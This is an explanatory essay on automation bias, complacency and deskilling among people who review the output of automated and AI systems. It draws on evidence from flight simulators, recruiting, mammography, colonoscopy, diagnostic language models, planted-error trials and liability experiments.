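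Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. When they trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became more accurate, but its compatibility was only 40%. Developers can raise compatibility by adding an extra penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. In their tests, a moderate penalty usually reduced accuracy only slightly, while pushing for very high compatibility reduced it more.

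A routing rule or combining formula that an organisation fitted to the old version of a system can go out of date in the same way. Before switching, the organisation can run both versions on the same past cases and list the kinds of case where the new one makes errors that the old one did not. It can then refit the rule or formula and show the list to the people who have the final say.

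## Keeping reviewers attentive and practised

A list of a system's weak spots helps reviewers only if they are still looking for errors. Someone who approves a system's answers all day and almost never finds a wrong one will probably check them less and less carefully. She may also get worse at work she used to do herself, and then she could miss an error even when she checks carefully.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described both problems in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour for something that hardly ever happens. Making operators copy readings into a log doesn't keep them alert, because people can write down numbers without noticing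 what they are.

Taking over is no easier, because an emergency leaves no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to do this. An emergency also tends to require unusual actions from someone who is out of practice. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

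Bainbridge also saw a more basic problem, which is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Operators can't follow the computer's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If their judgment wasn't good enough to run the plant, it may not be good enough to check the computer's decisions either. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published 30 years later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems remained.

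### How often people miss a machine's errors

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured the loss of attention with a simple flight simulator. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched for malfunctions. The software caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people and alternated every ten minutes between a low share and a high one for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent software were noticing substantially fewer of its failures than those with the variable software.

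*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version with 24 people in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the software caught 14 at its best and 9 at its worst. People whose software alternated between these levels were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those with consistent software stayed low. That rate did not differ significantly between consistently good and consistently poor software, so people seem to have relaxed because the software was predictable, not because it was accurate. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the people who had relaxed improved but did not catch up with the others.

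Complacency also depended on having other tasks. In the 1993 study, people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the software behaved.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a similar experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students used a flight simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

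Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed otherwise. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Psychologists call missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error, and both are forms of automation bias.

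These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. People can evidently doubt a system when asked about it and still not check its output.

Students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right and lost about 6 on the other 12. The aid would have done more harm than good only if errors on those 12 events had been at least 1.8 times as serious as errors on the rest. That could easily be true in a real cockpit, where the events an aid gets wrong may be the unusual ones.

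In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both arise when people give too little attention to what the automation is doing. This easily explains omission errors. It can also explain a commission error if the person never looks at the instrument that contradicts the machine's instruction. But some people may look and still believe the machine, and a clearer display would help them less.

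### When skipping the check makes sense

Even careful reviewers can stop checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who weighs the effort of checking against the chance that it will change her decision.

Suppose half of all applicants are suitable for a job. A machine gives each applicant a score, *s*, between 0 and 1, and suitable applicants tend to score higher. The machine's precision is *a*. When *a* is 1, the scores are useless, and as *a* grows they become nearly perfect. The recruiter can decide from the score alone, or she can study the application, which always shows whether the applicant is suitable but takes effort, *C*. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. If *C* is 0.2, she should study an application only when the score leaves her less than 80% sure of the right decision.

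The recruiter's final error rate follows in three steps.

1. In the model, an unsuitable applicant scores above any level *s* with probability (1 − *s*)^*a*, and a suitable applicant scores below 1 − *s* with the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant with score *s* is suitable are (*s*/(1 − *s*))^(*a* − 1).
2. She is 80% sure when these odds reach 4 to 1. If *a* is 2.5, this happens when *s*/(1 − *s*) is 4^(1/1.5), or 2.52, which means a score of 0.716. She accepts anyone above that score without studying the application and rejects anyone below 0.284.
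3. She makes a mistake only when the score is both decisive and wrong, which has a probability of 0.284^2.5, or 4.3%. If the machine decided alone, accepting everyone who scored above 0.5, it would be wrong in 0.5^2.5, or 18%, of cases.

The table repeats the calculation for a weaker machine (*a* = 1.5) and a stronger one (*a* = 5). The last column adds the recruiter's average effort to her average loss from errors.

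| Errors by the machine alone | Applications she doesn't study | Final errors | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0% | 0% | 0.200 |
| 35% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.194 |
| 18% | 61% | 4.3% | 0.121 |
| 3% | 94% | 1.2% | 0.024 |

Replacing the weakest machine with the middle one halves the machine's errors but triples the errors in the final decisions, because the recruiter stops studying most applications. Only a much better machine makes up for the missing checks.

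Every improvement leaves the recruiter better off, because she values the effort she saves more than she minds the extra mistakes. But her employer bears the consequences of those mistakes and gains nothing from her saved effort. This is a preference gap between the employer and the recruiter, and it can exist even if the machine's goal is exactly right.

Much of the result depends on the assumption that studying an application always reveals the truth. If she were still wrong 10% of the time after studying an application, whatever its score, the final error rates with the three machines would be about 13%, 10% and 2%. Each better machine would give better results, although the weakest would still give worse results than no machine. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification.

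The same assumption makes algorithm aversion look useful. A recruiter who has the best machine but believes it is the middle one studies 19% of applications instead of 6%, and her error rate falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. In the experiments described earlier, however, people who distrusted a good formula usually made worse decisions, because they relied on their own fallible judgment instead.

### The experiment with recruiters

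Dell'Acqua tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and picked out the applicants who were good enough at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions stated its approximate accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The results below cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

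| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Answers that followed the AI | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% AI. If the two AIs had the same effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored the answers on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account. On that measure, the 75% AI raised the average by 0.29 points and the 85% AI by 0.08, and the difference between the two was borderline statistically significant. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls these results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy figures.

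The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the idea that recruiters were paying less attention. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. The latter did not open significantly more sections of each application, so it is hard to know what they did with the extra time.

Dell'Acqua concludes that the weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters, raising their accuracy by about 3 points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. But both estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could be equal.

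### Whether the recruiters should be there at all

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws a different lesson from the same numbers. The recruiters lowered the score to 74% from the 85% the AI would have achieved alone, so for a simple prediction task like this, Collins would remove them instead of trying to keep them attentive.

The earlier override calculation supports this. Recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about 26 of every 100 answers. For accuracy to fall from 85% to 74.4%, roughly 8 of those overrides must have corrected an error and 18 must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% AI rejected about 47 answers in 100 and introduced as many errors as they corrected. A recruiter who accepted every answer would have scored higher than almost any colleague who stayed attentive.

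The experiment doesn't test the situation in the model, where a check always finds the truth. These recruiters were right only 72% of the time when they did the work themselves, and they probably had little information the AI lacked. In real hiring, a recruiter can learn more by phoning a former employer. Dell'Acqua points out that applicants now write résumés to get past screening software, which is a reason to keep someone who can recognise such résumés.

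Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference between the groups. The instructions described the better AI as "performing very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as "performing well" with "some". Recruiters may have responded to this wording instead of the percentages. If so, an employer could give people the more accurate AI with the less flattering description, and get the extra care without the extra errors. Collins would like a replication that varies each phrase separately, and expects the difference in recruiters' time to hold up better than the difference in their accuracy.

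### Losing the skill itself

Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video while the doctor works.

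Budzyń and colleagues (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics began using AI routinely and some afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. If routine use of AI caused the drop, doctors who had got used to it were missing adenomas in about one in 17 patients when they worked without it.

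The study compared two periods and did not assign anyone to AI at random, so the fall could be due to other changes between them, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats such evidence as a reason for further research rather than a demonstrated effect. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to having software point out growths might search less thoroughly without it, and could recover quickly once they noticed.

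A more recent study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

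| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but had no lasting effect, good or bad. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

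These results weaken the case for skill loss but don't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more growths, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill.

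People who learn with AI from the start might be worse off, because they never practise alone. The early evidence from colonoscopy is reassuring here too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors' later independent work and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Differences in talent or teaching could explain this, since the study had so few doctors and no random assignment.

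The 22 US recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), all of whom used generative AI at work, gave a gloomier account. Many described a loss of skill, which seemed worst among junior staff. The recruiters generally believed they still made the decisions, but AI was writing the job requirements, drawing up the scoring guides for interviews and summarising what candidates had said. A recruiter who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out, however attentive and skilled she is. Surati and colleagues recorded recruiters' impressions of their own work and did not test anyone's ability.

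Organisations need to preserve a skill that a machine replaces only if someone has to take over when the system fails, or if spotting the system's errors requires knowing how to do the work. Both conditions apply in a colonoscopy clinic that uses software to mark growths, because the software can break down and the doctor has to notice growths it misses.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

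Warnings and training help with some errors. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people training specifically about automation bias. The training reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the aid was silent and gave them nothing to be suspicious of.

Pairs in the same experiment were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. An organisation that requires two signatures on each decision should check that the second reviewer catches errors the first one missed.

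Giving reviewers fewer other tasks has better support, since people in the 1993 simulator study detected failures well when they had nothing else to do. But those sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching. Reviewers might therefore do best checking in short turns, with no other work during them.

Making a system's reliability vary had a large effect in the same simulator, but it makes the system less accurate. With the 1992 study's figures, software that alternates between catching 14 and 9 of 16 malfunctions catches 72% on average. If people catch 80% of the malfunctions it misses, the total is 94%. Software that always catches 14 of 16 (87.5%) would match that total only if people caught 55% of what it missed.

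The same method does harm when the system is very accurate. Suppose a system catches 99% of problems, and its owner lowers that rate to 90% for half of the time. Its average falls to 94.5%. Even if reviewers then catch 80% of what it misses, the total is 98.9%, slightly worse than the original system with no reviewer.

Planted errors could keep reviewers alert without making the system worse. The organisation would add cases with known wrong answers to a reviewer's workload, stop those answers from taking effect, and tell her afterwards whether she caught them. Airport security does something similar when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers may object less if they know that the organisation plants errors and keeps the system's real record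 separate.

Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the organisation adds 40 cases with planted errors. The reviewer then meets an error about once in 21 cases instead of once in 100, so each check is more likely to find something. The organisation can also estimate how many errors she catches. If she catches 30 of the 40, her true rate is probably between about 60% and 90%. A small department would need years to estimate it that precisely from real errors. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones, or she will learn to spot only the planted ones. None of the experiments described here tested this remedy directly.

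Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives. In the model, doubling the value of a correct decision to the recruiter has the same effect as halving the effort required. The recruiter then relies on the score alone only when it makes her at least 90% sure, and her final error rate with the middle machine falls from 4.3% to 1.5%. In the experiment, all the real recruiters could earn an accuracy bonus of up to $20. Because the experiment did not vary this bonus, the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

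The organisation can also require the reviewer to record her own answer before she sees the system's. She then has to look at every case, which keeps her in practice and gives the organisation the unaided answers it needs to measure overlap. The next section describes a trial that tested this arrangement with doctors who listened to heart sounds. The main risk is careless entries, which Bainbridge saw in logbooks. A reviewer who knows that the system's answer is coming can enter a guess, so the organisation should score the first answers as well as the final ones.

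Regular practice without the system is the most direct protection against losing a skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Very short breaks from manual work appear to do no harm. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated a task for ten minutes at a time and found no lasting drop in performance when people resumed doing it manually. Because the breaks were so short, this is weak evidence about how a year of using AI affects a doctor's skills.

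Practising on real cases without the system worsens results when the system helps. If the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had turned the AI off for one colonoscopy in ten, they would have found growths in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000, going by their results before and during its use. Simulators and recorded cases avoid this harm, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose using periods without AI to measure skill as well as maintain it. They divide the change in a person's unaided performance by the time between two tests. Someone who scores 80% in January and 76% in July is losing 8 points a year, even if her results with the AI are still improving. Di Santi and Florida have tried the measure only in a computer simulation.

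Ordinary work may provide too few cases for such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, a clinic would need about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period. None of the Norwegian doctors performed that many in any phase. A clinic could pool its doctors' results, but one doctor's sharp decline might not show in the average. Testing doctors on recorded examinations known to contain growths would give an answer sooner, since every recording is a chance to see whether the doctor finds one. About 80 recordings per test would be enough to detect a fall in one doctor's success rate from 80% to 60%.

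## Doctors advised by diagnostic AI

Clinical decision support is software that advises on diagnosis or treatment and usually leaves the final decision to a doctor. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Researchers have tested doctors in that role for more than twenty years, but many studies omit either the doctors' unaided score or the system's own score. Researchers need the first to tell whether the advice made the doctors' decisions worse, and without the second it is hard to tell whether the doctors should have deferred more.

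### Software that marks mammograms

In the 2000s, US radiologists adopted software that marks possible cancers on mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologist then decides whether each mark needs follow-up. The FDA approved this software, known as computer-aided detection, in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

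*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and their false alarm rates were about the same. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. This suggests that the software may have impaired their performance, but it was not assigned at random, and Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this smaller comparison. They did not measure the software's accuracy on its own, so the study can't show whether radiologists relied on it too much or too little.

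Radiologists had good reason to ignore most of the marks. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider, the software would reveal one extra cancer and add 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every 1,000 women. The absence of a mark seems to have misled doctors too. In a study reported by the medical news site Patient Care, doctors found 37.4% of the cancers that the software left unmarked when they worked without it, but only 30.1% when they used it. The software made almost no difference to how many of the marked cancers they found.

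An average can hide such effects. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read the same 180 mammograms with and without the software. The original researchers had found no significant average effect. The new analysis grouped the 60 cancers by how many unaided readers missed them, and the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases. The table gives the share of cancers that each party detected alone.

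| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 82% | 27% |
| 44 less skilled readers | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most skilled readers | 92% | 40% |

With the software's help, the less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers. The most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. Their detection rate fell from 40% to about 26%, roughly the software's level. This study includes all three scores, and they suggest that the most skilled readers deferred too much.

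However, the evidence is thin. The drop amounts to about 13 of 89 readings, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. They also picked the best readers by their unaided results, so some of those readers may have been lucky the first time. They think this had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they found.

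*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites an experiment in which correct computer advice helped physicians read electrocardiograms, but occasional wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were without help. In another study, cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases and went on to give unnecessary drugs in 10%.

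### Language models that outscore doctors

With large language models, the more obvious problem at first was that doctors didn't use the advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

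All three scores are available here, and they show no impairment. The physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as those without it and much worse than they could have done by adopting its answers, which suggests that they deferred to it too little. The gap between their score and GPT-4's may overstate how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis itself, because the score also gave credit for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis and for choosing the next steps. A language model can easily write a full list for every case. A later randomised trial, cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found that GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance when information about the patient arrived in stages.

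Systems have since become much stronger. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in Science, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

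The study compares the AI with doctors but reports no joint score, so the results don't show what would happen if doctors supervised the AI. They do give some idea of how hard supervision would be. The table assumes that the AI's errors and the doctor's are independent.

| In 100 cases | Very hard | Typical emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Only the physician is right | 6 | 9 |
| Only the AI is right | 53 | 42 |

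A physician who always kept her own diagnosis in the very hard cases would correct 6 errors and introduce 53. Many physicians probably also misdiagnose the cases the AI gets wrong, so she may correct fewer than 6.

A doctor might do better than this suggests, because a person can sometimes see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. She can also examine a real patient and may notice something the AI has no access to, which is impossible in a simulated case because it contains only what its writers put in. The study is strong evidence that the AI outperforms generalists at this task, but it doesn't do much to settle whether a hospital should remove them.

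### How much harm wrong advice does

In several experiments, researchers have planted errors in the advice to see whether doctors catch them. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the supposed AI was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82.3% and 45.5%.

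These radiologists deferred too much on the 12 images with wrong ratings. But the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so it can't show how they would have done with no advice.

The same limitation applies to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

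If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones must have been about 28 points. That is a serious loss, although many physicians must still have rejected the planted errors. The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training is not enough to make physicians immune to automation bias. It can't show whether training reduces that bias, because every participant had taken the course. The physician Sam Ashoo therefore goes too far when he concludes from the trial, in the newsletter article *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), that training made no difference.

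Doctors' accuracy can rise overall even when some of the AI's advice is wrong. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, 45 eye doctors and trainees judged whether 120 photographs showed glaucoma, and how severe it was. At least a week later, they repeated the task with an AI whose answers were deliberately wrong 30% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 48.4% to 59.6%, and they were right on 47.9% of the photographs the AI got wrong. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since nobody repeated the task without the AI. The AI alone would have scored 70%, so on the whole these doctors deferred to it too little.

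The effect of advice on overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong. Suppose correct advice raises a doctor's accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *l* points. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the average change is

(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*

This is positive when *e* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). If *g* is 10 and *l* is 30, the advice helps as long as less than a quarter of it is wrong. These doctors would lose 10 points in a trial with errors in half of the cases, but gain 6 in a hospital whose system was wrong in one case in ten. An experiment with planted errors can measure *l* well, but a hospital also needs *g* and the system's real error rate to predict the overall effect.

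The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues shows that whether AI advice helps or harms can depend on the measure. The 28 experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. Their average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But a common genetic test works reliably only if at least 25% of the cells come from the tumour, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that threshold.

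On this second measure, the experts switched to the AI's side of the line 67 times, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38. The 38 new errors are 7% of all 560 estimates made with the AI, which is the figure given at the beginning. They would be a larger share of the estimates that had been correct. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, even though more than half of these switches were to the wrong side of the line. Some switches may be ordinary variation, which could not be measured because no group estimated the same images twice without the AI.

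With a ten-second time limit, the experts gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight. They overturned correct judgments no more often than without the limit, but when they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without it.

### Whether doctors notice a failing system

A system's error rate can change after a hospital installs it, for example because the patients are different or an input is faulty. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a change. Its 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after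 that, and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants heard each sound and gave an answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not change significantly during the experiment. With the AI, average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten.

The participants seem to have deferred too little at first and too much later. With the good AI they scored 81%, but they would have scored 90% by accepting every answer. After it deteriorated, they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its errors, but they did worse than they would have by ignoring it. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

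Judging first did not help. On the last ten sounds, participants who had first committed to their own answer ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial is stronger evidence that judging first fails to protect against a malfunction than that it does harm. People who judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, even though those answers remained as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants wrongly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

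In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. This mismatch could have contributed to the drop, but the first answers were based on the same material and stayed about as accurate, so the AI's wrong advice is the likelier cause. A real malfunction would probably be less extreme and harder to spot.

First answers may still be useful to the hospital, even if they don't protect the individual decision. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She would disagree on 26% of sounds with an AI that is 90% accurate, and on half of them with one that is 50% accurate. Over ten sounds, she could easily attribute the extra disagreements to chance. If a hospital pooled ten first answers from each of 24 such doctors, the same drop in the AI's accuracy would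 raise disagreements from about 62 in 240 to about 120. The hospital would then have to find out whether the AI, the doctors or the patients had changed. Schlicker and colleagues also recommend that hospitals and developers monitor systems centrally, because they can see patterns across many patients.

Doctors may fail to notice errors even if they learn what happened to each patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 people who said they were physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. Meaningless labels, supposedly assigned by an AI, marked half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

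| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "High" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effect, "high" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Drug's rated effect, "low" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, but participants often withheld it from patients labeled "low". At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the "low" patients. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but participants still rated it as moderately effective.

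The labels also limited what the participants could learn. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients on average, which left only about three untreated, far too few to estimate how many would have recovered without the drug. Similarly, a doctor who always follows a system's advice never finds out how those patients would have fared under the alternative.

The experiments had no group without labels, so they can't show how much of the mistake the AI caused. People without an AI often overrate useless treatments too, especially when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label may have been sensible when the disease was unfamiliar and there was no other information, but it was less sensible to keep believing it after 60 patients.

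### How liability rewards agreement

A doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong also has to think about being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes experiments with mock juries by researchers including Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In the hypothetical cases, a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem than if it had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case.

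This can distort decisions in both directions. If a missed disease is nine times as harmful as a needless follow-up scan, the earlier rule for overrides implies that a doctor who cares only about the patient should order the scan whenever the chance of disease, given the AI's answer, is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose that ignoring an AI's warning doubles the doctor's loss from a miss, from 9 to 18. After a warning, she will order the scan whenever the chance of disease is above 1/19, or about 5%, so patients with a chance between 5% and 10% get scans that do more harm than good. If the AI's agreement halves her loss from a miss, from 9 to 4.5, she will order a scan only when the chance is above 18%. Patients the AI has cleared, but whose chance of disease is between 10% and 18%, then don't get scans they should have had. Liability creates a preference gap between doctor and patient, like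 the one between the recruiter and her employer.

Doctors can also be blamed when they follow the AI. In a 2024 policy quoted by Ashoo, the US Federation of State Medical Boards said that physicians should be accountable for any harm that results from their use of AI. According to Bettelheim, researchers at Johns Hopkins noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than the companies that sell the AI or the hospitals that adopt it. It is uncertain how these pressures balance in real courts, because there are few precedents and mock jurors decide invented cases.

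Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. A hospital that measures and records this rate therefore gives its doctors some protection when they have good reason to disagree with the AI. The hospital should also interpret a fall in overrides carefully, because it could mean that the AI has improved or that doctors have become more afraid of lawsuits. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would remove some of the pressure on doctors, but laws that protected only doctors who had followed the AI would give them another reason to defer to it.

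### Why some tools help and others don't

The mammography software detected only about a quarter of the cancers that readers found difficult, so it offered little help where they most needed it. An AI-enabled stethoscope seems to have done much better at catching cases that doctors miss. In a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease, it detected 92.3% of the cases of heart valve disease, compared with 46.2% for the usual examination with an ordinary stethoscope (HealthDay, 2026). These figures don't include false alarms, which also matter if each one sends a healthy person for further tests.

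Advice is also more useful when a doctor can check it quickly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor can immediately inspect any spot the software marks. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that concluded doctors find more polyps with AI assistance. Most polyps never become cancer, so this is promising but does not yet prove that patients' health improves. In the lung pathology trial described at the beginning, pathologists could also re-examine the tissue, and they corrected about 40 diagnoses for each one they changed from right to wrong.

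A language model's summary of medical research is much harder to check. As Ashoo points out, the conclusion can be wrong even when every citation is genuine, so the doctor may have to redo the reasoning. Ashoo also describes a 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

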